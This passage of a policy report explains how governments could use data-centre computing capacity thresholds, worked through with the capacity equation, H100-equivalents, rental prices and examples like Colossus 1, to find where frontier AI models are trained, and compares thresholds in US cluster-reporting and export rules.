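# Using data-centre computing capacity to see where frontier AI models are trained

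## What a data centre's capacity says about the models it could train

Companies train frontier AI models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time, in very large data centres. These are buildings full of networked computers, with the power supply and cooling to keep them running. The speed of a data centre's chips limits how large a model anyone could train there in a given time. A government that wants to know where companies make such models can therefore start by setting a threshold for computing capacity, listing the sites above it, and finding out who runs and uses them. A site's capacity reveals a good deal about the models trained there, but less than a government might hope, which limits how much it can learn this way.

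### Training, inference and AI chips

Today's AI models are neural networks, which consist of very long lists of numbers, called parameters, and rules for combining them. A training run uses data to set the parameters. Chips pass the data through the network, measure how far its predictions miss, adjust the parameters slightly, and repeat. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips weeks or months. Inference is running the finished model to get an answer or carry out a task.

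Producing a single answer takes far less computing than a training run, but models produce a great many answers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), a paper by nineteen researchers from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and elsewhere, says that most AI computing is used for inference. It relies on a handful of company estimates, ranging from 60 per cent at Google (2019 to 2021) to 90 per cent at Amazon, which include uses such as web search and voice assistants. The share appears to be lower for a frontier developer. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates who owns and uses AI chips, estimates that OpenAI divided its 2025 computing about evenly between inference and research and development, which includes training. On either paper's figures, a large AI data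 centre may not be training any models.

The same chips can train models and run them for users (inference). According to Epoch AI's data on chip clusters, an AI chip has very fast memory, support for short number formats that give up precision for speed, and circuits for multiplying matrices (grids of numbers), which makes up most of a neural network's arithmetic. Nvidia's H100 is the usual reference chip. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) reports that training keeps thousands of chips near full power for several days to several months, while the power used for inference rises and falls with users' daily and weekly activity.

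### The capacity equation

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal part, and the total FLOP spent on a training run is the usual measure of its size. FLOP/s, operations per second, is a speed, and belongs to a chip or a data centre. The two relate as kilometres do to kilometres per hour, so the equation that connects them is the one for distance, with a correction for slow traffic:

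total training computation = peak speed × utilisation × time

In symbols, C = P × U × T, where C is in FLOP, P in FLOP/s and T in seconds. P is the number of chips multiplied by the peak speed of each. U is utilisation, the share of the theoretical peak that the run achieves, and it falls well short of 1 because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or for results from other chips. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives 30 to 50 per cent as typical for large training runs. (Power engineers use the same word for something else. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* has utilisation "often approaching 80%" in training, which appears to describe how busy the chips are and how much electricity they draw. Anyone who put that figure into the equation would get about double the right answer.)

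A site with 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s, has a combined peak of 10^19 FLOP/s. At 40 per cent utilisation it delivers 4 × 10^18 useful operations each second, so a training run of a hundred days (8.64 million seconds) comes to about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. That is about 3.5 times the threshold in the EU AI Act. With twice the chips, the same run would take fifty days if utilisation stayed the same. An official can also choose the size of model that matters and the time a developer would be willing to wait, then solve the equation for P, the capacity a data centre would need.

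Neural networks mostly multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. Some measuring software counts each multiplication and addition together as one operation, while chip makers count them as two. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* uses the chip makers' convention. Mixing the two conventions makes an estimate wrong by a factor of two.

Real sites also hold several kinds of chip, which makes chip counts hard to compare, so capacity is commonly given in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Methodology* adds up the peak speeds of all the chips at a site when working with 8-bit numbers, then divides by the H100's 1.979 × 10^15 operations per second. (Nvidia's data sheet lists twice that speed because it assumes the chip can skip many of the zeros, which frontier training runs mostly don't do.) At Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, company statements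 add up to about 230,000 Nvidia chips of three types. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) converts them to 5.46 × 10^20 operations per second, or 276,000 H100-equivalents. The world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, according to an Epoch AI count reported in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

An H100-equivalent measures only peak arithmetic performance. It doesn't account for memory or the network between chips, which also affect whether a site is suitable for training. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) includes among its unsolved research questions how such specifications affect the suitability of a chip or cluster. US export controls use a different measure, total processing performance.

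### The model, the site and the use

People who discuss AI computing easily confuse how much computation a model took to train, how much a site could deliver, and what a customer is doing at that site today. These are separate questions, and different people know the answers.

Only those who trained a model know for certain how much computation it took, but outsiders can estimate the amount if the developer publishes enough detail. OpenAI reported that training iGPT-L, a version of its ImageGPT model, took the equivalent of one V100 chip running for roughly 2,500 days. *Estimation* calculates from this that the training used 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP, assuming 16-bit numbers and 30 per cent utilisation. OpenAI published no such figure for GPT-4, so Epoch AI based its estimate on secondhand reports about the hardware and the duration. It grades that estimate as speculative, which allows for the true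 value being about 31 times higher or lower.

A site's capacity is far easier to learn than its actual use, because much of the evidence is public. Epoch AI compiled its Colossus 1 figures from satellite images, cooling equipment, regulatory filings and company disclosures. Applying the equation to those figures, at 40 per cent utilisation for a hundred days, gives about 1.9 × 10^27 FLOP, a rough upper estimate of what someone could train there in that time. It does not show the training compute of any actual model, since developers use most of their research computing for other things. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went into the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research. This estimate covers one company in one year,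 but it suggests that inferring a model's training compute from its developer's total capacity could give a figure ten or more times too high.

A data centre can also be less suitable for training than its chip count suggests. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that SpaceX ran into communication delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centres, and rented the site out. This account is secondhand, but if it is right, Colossus 1 was a worse place to train SpaceX's own model, Grok, than one would expect from its 276,000 H100-equivalents, and counting the chips would not have revealed the problem.

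The use of a site is the hardest of the three to see, partly because the operator that runs a data centre may differ from the customer that uses its chips. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*; they rent it from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle, CoreWeave and others. Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* recounts that Colossus 1 once served its owner, the developer xAI, which SpaceX had acquired in February 2026. In May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would use all of the site's capacity, more than 300 megawatts. One frontier developer thus replaced another at one of the larger AI sites in the world. In mid-June Epoch AI looked at new satellite images of the site and noted no major changes since February, though solar panels had been added next to the building.

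The public knows about the handover because Anthropic chose to announce it. The announcement linked the new capacity to higher usage limits for paying customers, which suggests inference but doesn't rule out training. The capacity could also change hands again. IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* reports, from a filing Anthropic made in November 2026, that either side can cancel its agreements on 90 days' notice after initial periods ending in January and March 2027. Knowing who the customer is also doesn't show what the chips are doing, because "a datacentre rarely runs one job at a time" (*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, 2026). A large training run may share the building with smaller ones and with fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model.

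### Why officials look to hardware

Data centres are still a better place to start than the models themselves, because a trained model is a file that anyone who holds it can copy and a thief can steal. Sastry and colleagues add that running one copy takes relatively little hardware, so a regulator who waited until a model was in use could not expect to find all the places where it was running. Training a frontier model happens earlier and takes a great deal of hardware in a form that is hard to hide.

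Sastry and colleagues base their case on four properties of computing hardware and on the premise that computation matters a great deal for frontier capability. The computation used to train notable AI systems doubled about every six months from 2010, growing some 350 million times in thirteen years. Chip performance per dollar doubled only every two years or more, so most of the growth had to come from companies buying more chips. They kept buying because larger training runs had reliably produced better models. If that continues, anyone training a frontier model will need one of a limited number of very large data centres. Sastry and colleagues call training computation a proxy, however, and accept that a small specialised model can be dangerous without needing anything close to a site that large.

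The machines are detectable. In early 2024 the paper described clusters of tens of thousands of chips drawing up to dozens of megawatts; one with 20,000 H100s would need more than 25. The argument has become stronger since then, as Colossus 1 has 340 megawatts for its computing equipment. The machines are also excludable, meaning their holder can keep others from using them. A chip busy with one customer's work is not available to another, and its operator can cut a user off, whereas nobody can take back a published algorithm. They are quantifiable because people can count chips and look up their speeds, and the capacity equation needs both numbers. Finally, the supply chain is concentrated. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. The paper also cites Nvidia's share of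 over 90 per cent in designing graphics chips for data centres, a figure that leaves out the AI chips Google and Amazon design for themselves.

In the paper's ratings, hardware scores high on all four properties, while data, algorithms and trained models score low on detectability. For listing sites, detectability and measurability matter most. Excludability matters more for enforcing a rule than for seeing who is subject to it, and concentrated supply helps mainly because a few sellers should have records of where their chips went.

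The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* sets out the same premise and four properties as Sastry and colleagues, and puts TSMC's share at about 90 per cent. Because the brief draws on their work, it is more a sign of how widely their reasoning has been accepted than independent confirmation of it. It also raises the practical difficulty that a developer facing hardware checks in one country can rent capacity in another.

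Sastry and colleagues note that some data centres could be underground or inside other industrial buildings, although they knew of no AI supercomputer hidden in this way. The more important limit they give is that finding an AI data centre is not enough to identify the models in it. The owner would also have to monitor and report how customers use the machines, which raises privacy questions, and separate AI work from everything else on the premises. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* treats doing this reliably as an unsolved problem, especially when customers disguise their activity or split it between several providers.

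### What "visibility" means

Sastry and colleagues use "visibility" broadly, to mean a government's ability to understand how people develop, deploy and use AI, and which of those people matter most at the frontier. They want it because the authorities can't penalise a firm for ignoring legally required safety measures during training until they know it has done so. The UN board's brief refers more narrowly to "visibility into where and by whom" frontier models are being trained.

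A capacity threshold can supply only a list of the sites able to train high-risk models, with the operator and users of each. In the autumn of 2026, the entry for Colossus 1 would have given its location as Memphis, its capacity as 276,000 H100-equivalents, its operator as SpaceX's AI subsidiary and its customer as Anthropic. Officials could not have told from the entry whether Anthropic was training a model there or serving one to the public, but they would have known which two companies to ask.

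## Choosing a measure and calculating the threshold

An official who wants a list of data centres that could train frontier models has to choose a unit of measurement and a threshold. The unit could be the number of chips, their combined peak speed, total processing performance, electrical power or money. To calculate the threshold from the capacity equation, the official must first decide how large a training run matters and either how long a developer would wait for it or how much it would pay. These decisions are harder than the arithmetic, and one of them can change the threshold by a factor of fifty.

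### Chips, speed, power or money

Chips are easy to count, and the count can be checked against the operator's inventory, the seller's invoices or an on-site inspection, but chips differ too much in speed for a count alone to be a good measure of computing capacity. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) puts the 16-bit peak of each chip in Nvidia's GB200 servers at 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s, about two and a half times the H100's, so 20,000 of them match about 50,000 H100s. The word "chip" is also ambiguous. Epoch AI warns that a GB200 is a "superchip" containing two B200 processors, and that the server sold as the GB200 NVL72 holds 72 B200s. Companies that mention 50,000 "GB200 NVL72 chips" usually mean 50,000 B200s, but a reader who took them to mean superchips would count 100,000 B200s.

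Peak speed accounts for the differences between chips, and anyone with the inventory and the makers' data sheets can check the total. But a chip has several peak speeds, depending on the number format. It can process about twice as many 8-bit numbers per second as 16-bit ones, so the H100's 16-bit peak is half the 8-bit figure used to calculate H100-equivalents.

The US executive order on AI of October 2023 required reports on computing clusters above 10^20 operations per second, as Sastry and colleagues recount, but it didn't specify a number format. A new order revoked it in January 2025, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). The threshold is equivalent to about 50,500 H100s at 8 bits or about 101,000 at 16 bits, so the owner of a cluster of 70,000 H100s could have argued that it was above or below the threshold.

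The "sparse" speeds in Nvidia's data sheets assume that the chip skips zeros, which doubles the figure again. Nvidia gives 360 × 10^15 FLOP/s at 16 bits for a GB200 NVL72, and *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* divides this by 72 chips, and then by two to remove the sparsity factor, to get 2.5 × 10^15 per chip. Using the H100's sparse 8-bit figure, 25,300 chips would reach 10^20 operations per second, a quarter of the number needed at 16 bits without sparsity.

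A threshold in operations per second must therefore specify the number format and exclude sparse figures. Epoch AI uses the 8-bit peak for its data-centre estimates because, to the best of its knowledge, most frontier training runs now use 8-bit floating-point numbers. For its list of chip clusters, it uses the highest peak a chip reaches at 32, 16 or 8 bits, which also works for older chips without a fast 8-bit mode. Neither convention covers 4-bit numbers, which researchers are already testing for training.

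Total processing performance (TPP), the measure used in US export controls, avoids much of this problem. It is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. The H100's TPP is 15,832 at either 8 bits (1,979 × 8) or 16 bits (989.5 × 16). *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the older A100 a speed of 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which makes its TPP 4,992, so one H100 counts for slightly more than three A100s. A site's TPP would be the sum over its chips, about 8 × 10^8 for 50,500 H100s. Chip sellers already need each chip's TPP to know which export rules apply, so officials could check a site's declaration against the sellers' figures.

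TPP assumes that halving the bit length doubles a chip's speed. A chip with unusually fast 4-bit arithmetic would get a high TPP even if it trained models at 8 bits no faster than competing chips. TPP also isn't a speed, so an official who starts from a training run measured in FLOP has to divide TPP by a bit length, and so still has to choose a format.

IT power, the electricity available to the computing equipment, is the measure outsiders can check best. Utilities know roughly how much power they supply, and Epoch AI can estimate IT power from cooling equipment in satellite images. By its own analysis, its estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time. Colossus 1's 340 megawatts come to about 1.2 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. At that rate, a data centre would need 62 megawatts to perform 10^20 8-bit operations per second.

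But a power figure doesn't separate AI chips from ordinary servers, and it may cover the whole facility, including cooling. Epoch AI assumes by default that peak facility power is 1.2 times IT power for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 times elsewhere, so a "100-megawatt" site may have 83 or 71 megawatts for its computers. And if a new generation of chips does twice as much arithmetic per watt, a 62-megawatt threshold will leave out sites up to twice as fast as the official had in mind.

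The cost of building a data centre shows who could afford to train a model, and auditors and lenders can check it. Heim and Koessler count the link between computation and cost as an advantage of training-compute thresholds, because a high threshold then exempts small developers. But identical hardware can sell at very different prices. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* relays a report that a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips, about $600,000 on the international market, sold for $2.8 million in China in October 2026. At those prices, a Chinese site would reach a dollar threshold with about a fifth of the hardware needed elsewhere.

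For a legal threshold, peak speed in a named format without sparsity is the best of these measures, and TPP is a reasonable alternative where officials already know it from export licensing. IT power is also worth collecting, because officials can compare it with the speed an operator declares and should ask about any mismatch.

### Memory and the links between chips

Like H100-equivalents, all these measures leave out memory and networking. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) reports that slow memory is easy to miss because monitoring software may still show the chips as busy while they do less useful arithmetic.

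The links between chips matter because a frontier model is too large for the memory of one chip. Developers split it across many chips, which have to exchange results at every step of training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical guide, puts this communication overhead at roughly 10 to 15 per cent with 64 chips. If developers also divide the model's layers into four consecutive stages, like stations on an assembly line, the stages stand idle for another 15 to 25 per cent of the time while the line fills and empties. On a cluster of 512 chips, assigning a job to machines at random can make it two to three times slower because the network becomes congested.

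*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) accepts computation as a strong primary trigger but argues that judging a system's practical training capacity also requires considering factors such as bandwidth. The threshold itself could include a minimum bandwidth. The 2023 order, for example, covered only clusters with links faster than 100 gigabits per second.

Adding a second condition gives companies another way to stay below the threshold. The US export controls of October 2022 applied to chips that had both fast arithmetic and fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800, an A100 with slower links. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* cites the A800 as an example of a loophole: it complied with the rules, could still do complex AI work, and was a top seller in China until new controls arrived a year later.

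Leaving bandwidth out of the threshold is the safer mistake, because slow memory and slow links can only reduce a site's useful speed. A good network can't make up for a peak speed that is too low for a given run. A site above the threshold may turn out to be badly suited to training, and its operator can explain that in its report. It is often unclear how badly suited a site is. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* lists as unresolved how much efficiency a developer loses by using many weak chips instead of fewer strong ones with the same total speed.

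### A threshold based on time

Rearranging the capacity equation gives the peak speed a site needs to finish a run in a given time:

capacity = run size ÷ (utilisation × duration)

A 90-day training run lasts 7.776 million seconds, which at 40 per cent utilisation is equivalent to 3.11 million seconds at full speed. Completing 10^26 FLOP in that time requires a peak speed of 3.2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, or about 16,200 H100-equivalents at the H100's 8-bit speed. At Colossus 1's ratio of power to speed, a site with that capacity needs about 20 megawatts.

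The same calculation for other run sizes and durations, still at 40 per cent utilisation, gives these capacities, with 8-bit H100-equivalents in brackets:

| Size of training run | 30 days | 90 days | 365 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 9.6 × 10^18 FLOP/s (4,900) | 3.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s (1,600) | 7.9 × 10^17 FLOP/s (400) |
| 10^26 FLOP | 9.6 × 10^19 FLOP/s (48,700) | 3.2 × 10^19 FLOP/s (16,200) | 7.9 × 10^18 FLOP/s (4,000) |
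| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 4.8 × 10^20 FLOP/s (243,700) | 1.6 × 10^20 FLOP/s (81,200) | 4.0 × 10^19 FLOP/s (20,000) |

The smallest and largest entries differ by a factor of about 600, so everything depends on which cell the official can defend.

The run sizes correspond to real thresholds and models. The EU AI Act uses 10^25 FLOP and the revoked US order used 10^26. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models grows roughly fivefold a year, so developers have probably done larger runs by now and published nothing about them. On these assumptions, Colossus 1 could finish a run the size of Grok 4's in about 27 days.

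There is also some disagreement about what belongs to a training run. Heim and Koessler would count only the main large run and leave out later fine-tuning. They estimate that fine-tuning takes around 1 per cent of the main run's computation in most cases. The highest figure they knew of, apart from one small robotics model, was about 14 per cent. The preamble of the EU AI Act includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data as well. Adding 14 per cent would barely move the threshold, but those figures are from 2024. Developers have since relied much more on reinforcement learning after the main run, so the gap between the two ways of counting has probably grown.

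The duration is a guess about how long developers are willing to train a model. Around 2024, large runs often took up to 90 days. Epoch AI looked at 38 large language models released since 2020 and found that training time at the frontier grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year. At that rate, 90 days would become about 176 after two years, and a site would need only about half the capacity in the 90-day column to do the same amount of computation.

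Training time can't keep growing like this for long, because very long runs stop being worthwhile. A developer who wants the best possible model by a certain date can start now and train for longer, or start later with better chips and better methods. Suppose that chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g per year, and that the developer has to settle on both at the start. A run of T years that ends on the chosen date then achieves an amount of useful work proportional to

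T × e^(−gT)

which is greatest when T = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold each year and that hardware performance per dollar improves 1.35 times. That makes g = ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.40, and the best length is 0.71 years. This matches the 8.6 months that Epoch AI gives as the longest sensible run, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months because the rates of progress are uncertain. On the current trend frontier runs will reach that length around May 2027, though the range there runs from August 2025 to September 2029.

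A developer training for 8.6 months needs only 5,600 H100-equivalents to reach 10^26 FLOP. An 8.6-month run is a better basis for a cautious threshold than a 365-day run, because it reflects what a commercial developer would want to do. But a group that cared more about avoiding attention than about having the best model on a given date could train for longer on a smaller site.

### What utilisation to assume

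Published figures fall on both sides of the 40 per cent in the table. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends that engineers aim for more than 40 per cent. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, assume 50 per cent at 8 bits when they estimate what existing models cost to train. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a much lower measured figure of 21 per cent for steady training on B300 chips, and 18 per cent once it includes the slow periods after restarts. These figures come from one model, so they don't establish that 18 per cent is typical, but they do show that an actual run can fall far below an engineering target.

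Utilisation is also easy to leave out altogether. Heim and Koessler illustrate the difference between FLOP and FLOP/s with an A100 that performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week, and they note that the example is simplified. At 40 per cent utilisation, the same chip would perform about 7.5 × 10^19 FLOP.

The number format also affects utilisation, though less obviously. Utilisation is a share of peak speed, which depends on the format. The 18 per cent for Beam is a share of the 16-bit peak. If the 8-bit peak is twice as high, as it is on the H100, the same training speed is only 9 per cent of the 8-bit peak. H100-equivalents are based on the 8-bit peak, so the equation should use 9 per cent. A run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days would then take about 72,000 H100-equivalents, well over four times the figure in the table.

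Even a developer that trains at 8 bits doesn't get the doubling in speed that the peak figures imply. *LLMQ* (2025), a paper on software for training models on consumer graphics cards, found that switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers sped up training by about 50 per cent for sufficiently large models. It describes this as generally in line with other 8-bit software. With that speed-up, a run that reached 40 per cent of the 16-bit peak would reach about 30 per cent of the 8-bit peak (0.4 × 1.5 ÷ 2), and the threshold for 10^26 FLOP in 90 days would rise from 16,200 to 21,700 H100-equivalents.

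Forty per cent of the 8-bit peak is therefore probably a little optimistic. For a reporting threshold, overestimating utilisation is safer than underestimating it because it produces a lower threshold. At worst, a few sites that would have needed four months for the run instead of three will have to report.

### A threshold based on a budget

Some officials will find it more natural to start from money and ask which sites could carry out a $100 million training run. They would first calculate the size of the run from the budget.

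training computation = (budget ÷ price per chip-hour) × 3,600 × utilisation × chip speed

EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that an index of completed rentals put the H100 at $2.74 an hour in mid-October 2026. At that price, a budget of $100 million pays for 36.5 million chip-hours. Each chip-hour (3,600 seconds) yields 2.85 × 10^18 FLOP at 8 bits and 40 per cent utilisation, so the total is 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP. In the autumn of 2026, a threshold of $100 million was therefore nearly the same as one of 10^26 FLOP.

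To convert a cost threshold into a site's capacity, the official again has to choose a duration. For a given type of chip, utilisation and chip speed then no longer affect the calculation. Over 90 days, or 2,160 hours, $100 million rents 16,900 H100s at $2.74 an hour each. This removes the most technical input but adds the price, which is no easier to estimate.

EconoTimes reports a median of $3.53 for advertised H100 prices in the same week. Nebius, a cloud company, raised its price to $4.50 from 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*, and IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, lists Amazon's on-demand rate at $6.88. Long contracts cost less. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* puts one-year contracts at $1.70 in October 2025 and $2.35 by March 2026. For the same $100 million the results are:

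| Price per H100-hour | Training computation | H100s for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| $1.70 (one-year contract, October 2025) | 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP | 27,200 |
| $2.35 (one-year contract, March 2026) | 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP | 19,700 |
| $2.74 (completed rentals, October 2026) | 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP | 16,900 |
| $3.53 (median advertised, October 2026) | 8.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 13,100 |
| $4.50 (Nebius, October 2026) | 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP | 10,300 |
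| $6.88 (Amazon on demand, October 2026) | 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 6,700 |

Someone renting thousands of chips for months would negotiate a contract, so the upper half of the table is more realistic for a frontier developer. Chips with a listed price may also be unavailable. SemiAnalysis found that on-demand capacity for every type of chip was sold out in early 2026.

Rents for different chips also change at different rates. Between January and October 2026 they rose 35 per cent for the H100, 120 per cent for the B200 and 160 per cent for the H200, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. The newer B300 cost $4.55 an hour in November 2025, $7.72 at the end of October 2026 and $7.19 in late November, according to an index in The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*. *Beam Model Technical Report* gives the B300's 16-bit peak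 as 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s. If its 8-bit peak is twice that, $100 million would have paid for 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP in November 2025 and 9 × 10^25 a year later, over a third less. The market may be changing direction again, as The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply in the last weeks of November.

A law that defined its threshold in dollars would cover different sites from one quarter to the next as prices changed, even if nobody had installed or removed a chip. A dollar budget is more useful for choosing the size of a training run, after which the threshold should be set in FLOP/s.

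Building a site costs far more than renting one for a single run. Epoch AI estimates that each gigawatt of IT power costs $38 billion, of which $26 billion pays for servers and networks and $12 billion for the building, land and utilities. At that rate, the 20 megawatts needed for 16,200 H100-equivalents cost about $760 million, while renting the same number of H100s for 90 days at $2.74 an hour each costs $96 million. Rent would take nearly two years to reach $760 million, a figure that excludes the owner's bills for electricity and staff. A developer that spent $100 million on building would get about 2,100 H100-equivalents, which would take a year to perform 5.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

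One reason to apply the threshold to the site, rather than to the wealth of whoever uses it, is that a company that could never pay for a $760 million data centre can rent one for three months. Research budgets can also mislead, because final training runs may take only a small share of them, as OpenAI's did in 2024. An official who put a developer's whole research budget into the formula would greatly overestimate the size of the run.

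### Which assumption matters most

Run size has the largest effect on the starting threshold of 16,200 H100-equivalents, changing it by a factor of 50 between 10^25 and 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Duration has the next largest effect, a factor of 12 between 30 days and a year. The rental prices above differ by a factor of four. Using 16-bit instead of 8-bit numbers doubles the threshold if utilisation stays at 40 per cent of the relevant peak, and varying utilisation between 30 and 50 per cent changes it by a factor of 1.7. Utilisation would matter as much as price only if it could be as low as Beam's figure.

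Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from deciding which models deserve attention, a policy question that better engineering data won't settle. A treaty designed to halt frontier development, for example, leads to a very low threshold. Scher and colleagues propose monitoring training runs above 10^22 FLOP and allowing no more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s at 40 per cent utilisation reach 10^22 FLOP in nine days.

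Heim and Koessler describe a trade-off in setting training-compute thresholds, since a low threshold includes too many harmless models and a high one leaves out dangerous ones. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats a threshold below the frontier as the most cautious choice but warns of unnecessary burdens. It adds that a threshold at the frontier may come too late, because models there may already have dangerous capabilities. The same trade-off applies to sites, where it can be roughly quantified.

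If the world had 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, at most about 310 sites could have had the 48,700 needed to perform 10^26 FLOP in 30 days. At most about 920 could have had the 16,200 needed to do it in 90 days, and at most about 2,700 could have had the 5,600 needed to do it in 8.6 months. The real numbers must be well below these ceilings, because the biggest sites hold many times the minimum and some chips are in places too small to count. The world total has grown since January 2026, which raises the ceilings, but they still indicate how much paperwork each threshold might create for an authority.

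The number of models also matters for planning, because someone has to follow up the reports. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) cites estimates of about 30 publicly available models above 10^25 FLOP and two above 10^26 in April 2025. Its median forecasts for the end of 2028 are 165 models above 10^25 and 81 above 10^26. Epoch AI projects tens to hundreds of models above 10^26 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* warns that regulators who underestimate these numbers may lack the staff to apply their own rules, or may burden too many companies.

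Missing a site usually does more harm than collecting a needless report. The operator of a harmless site loses some time filling in a form, but if a developer is training a frontier model at a site below the threshold, the authority has no report to follow up. This is a reason to choose the long durations and low thresholds, provided that the form is short and someone reads it. An authority that can handle only a few hundred reports might have to settle for the 30-day threshold of 48,700 H100-equivalents. It would then receive no report about a site with 40,000, which could finish the same run in 37 days.

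## Comparing the thresholds in laws and proposals

Governments and researchers have proposed thresholds for computing capacity that range from 16 H100s to about 50,500. The thresholds differ mostly because they were set for different purposes, so an official who borrows one also needs to know what it was for. One can compare them by calculating what a site exactly at each threshold could train in 90 days at 40 per cent of its 8-bit peak speed.

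### Reporting large clusters in the United States

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, called for something close to a general register of large AI sites. It directed the Secretary of Commerce to require anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. According to the summary in the Federal Register (2024), this applied to "companies, individuals, or other organizations or entities", so a developer with its own data centre would have had to report as well. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes the requirement too narrowly, as a duty on cloud providers.

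A site at the order's threshold, 10^20 operations per second with links faster than 100 gigabits per second, could perform 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. That is about three times the 10^26 FLOP at which the same order required developers to report a model. The site would reach 10^26 FLOP in 29 days, so the two thresholds match only for a run of about a month. Someone with 16,200 H100s could have spent 90 days training a reportable model on a cluster that nobody had to report. The government would have relied on the developer to disclose the run, with no hardware report to check the disclosure against.

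In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, proposed a rule to make this reporting routine. Companies would have reported every quarter on their clusters and models, including any planned for the next six months. Because large sites take a long time to build, officials could have used this notice to ask about a site before any training began there. A company that no longer met the criteria would have had to keep filing until it had confirmed in seven quarterly reports that nothing had changed.

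According to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024), BIS's proposal kept the thresholds at 10^20 operations per second for clusters and 10^26 operations for models, but raised the networking condition from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. This change would have exempted clusters with links between those two speeds, however many chips they had. BIS also planned to send follow-up questions to each company that notified it.

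The proposal relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president collect information about whether US industry can support national defence. BIS wanted to know how many US companies had the hardware to develop powerful models, whether military suppliers could depend on those models, and how well their developers protected them from theft. A high threshold suits that purpose because the government was tracking a small number of leading companies, most of them well known, and had less need to worry about hidden smaller sites.

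President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. (*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* attributes the revocation to Executive Order 14179, which he signed three days later.) Commerce appears never to have finalised the proposed rule, and the revocation removed the instruction the rule was meant to carry out. As of early December 2026, neither the order nor the proposed rule requires anyone to report a cluster.

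*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that the order nevertheless showed that this kind of reporting was administratively workable, even if nobody tested it against companies determined to evade it. The evidence that it was workable is thin. The Federal Register describes one mandatory survey, which BIS sent on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop powerful models. A company that owned a large cluster but didn't develop models may never have received it, and the quarterly reports never began. The survey shows that BIS could get answers from developers it already knew about, which is easier than finding the other companies a register would need to include.

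### Rationing chips by country

The AI Diffusion Rule governed exports of advanced US chips. The Biden administration published it as BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) on 15 January 2025, five days before leaving office. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) explains that the rule divided countries into three groups. The United States and its closest partners had almost unrestricted access to advanced chips, while China, Russia, Iran and other countries under US arms embargoes had none. Dozens of countries in between, including India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates, each had a national cap on the total processing performance (TPP) of the chips they could import.

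The cap was 790 million TPP per country up to the end of 2027, or about 49,900 H100s. That is slightly less than the capacity of a single site at the 2023 order's threshold.

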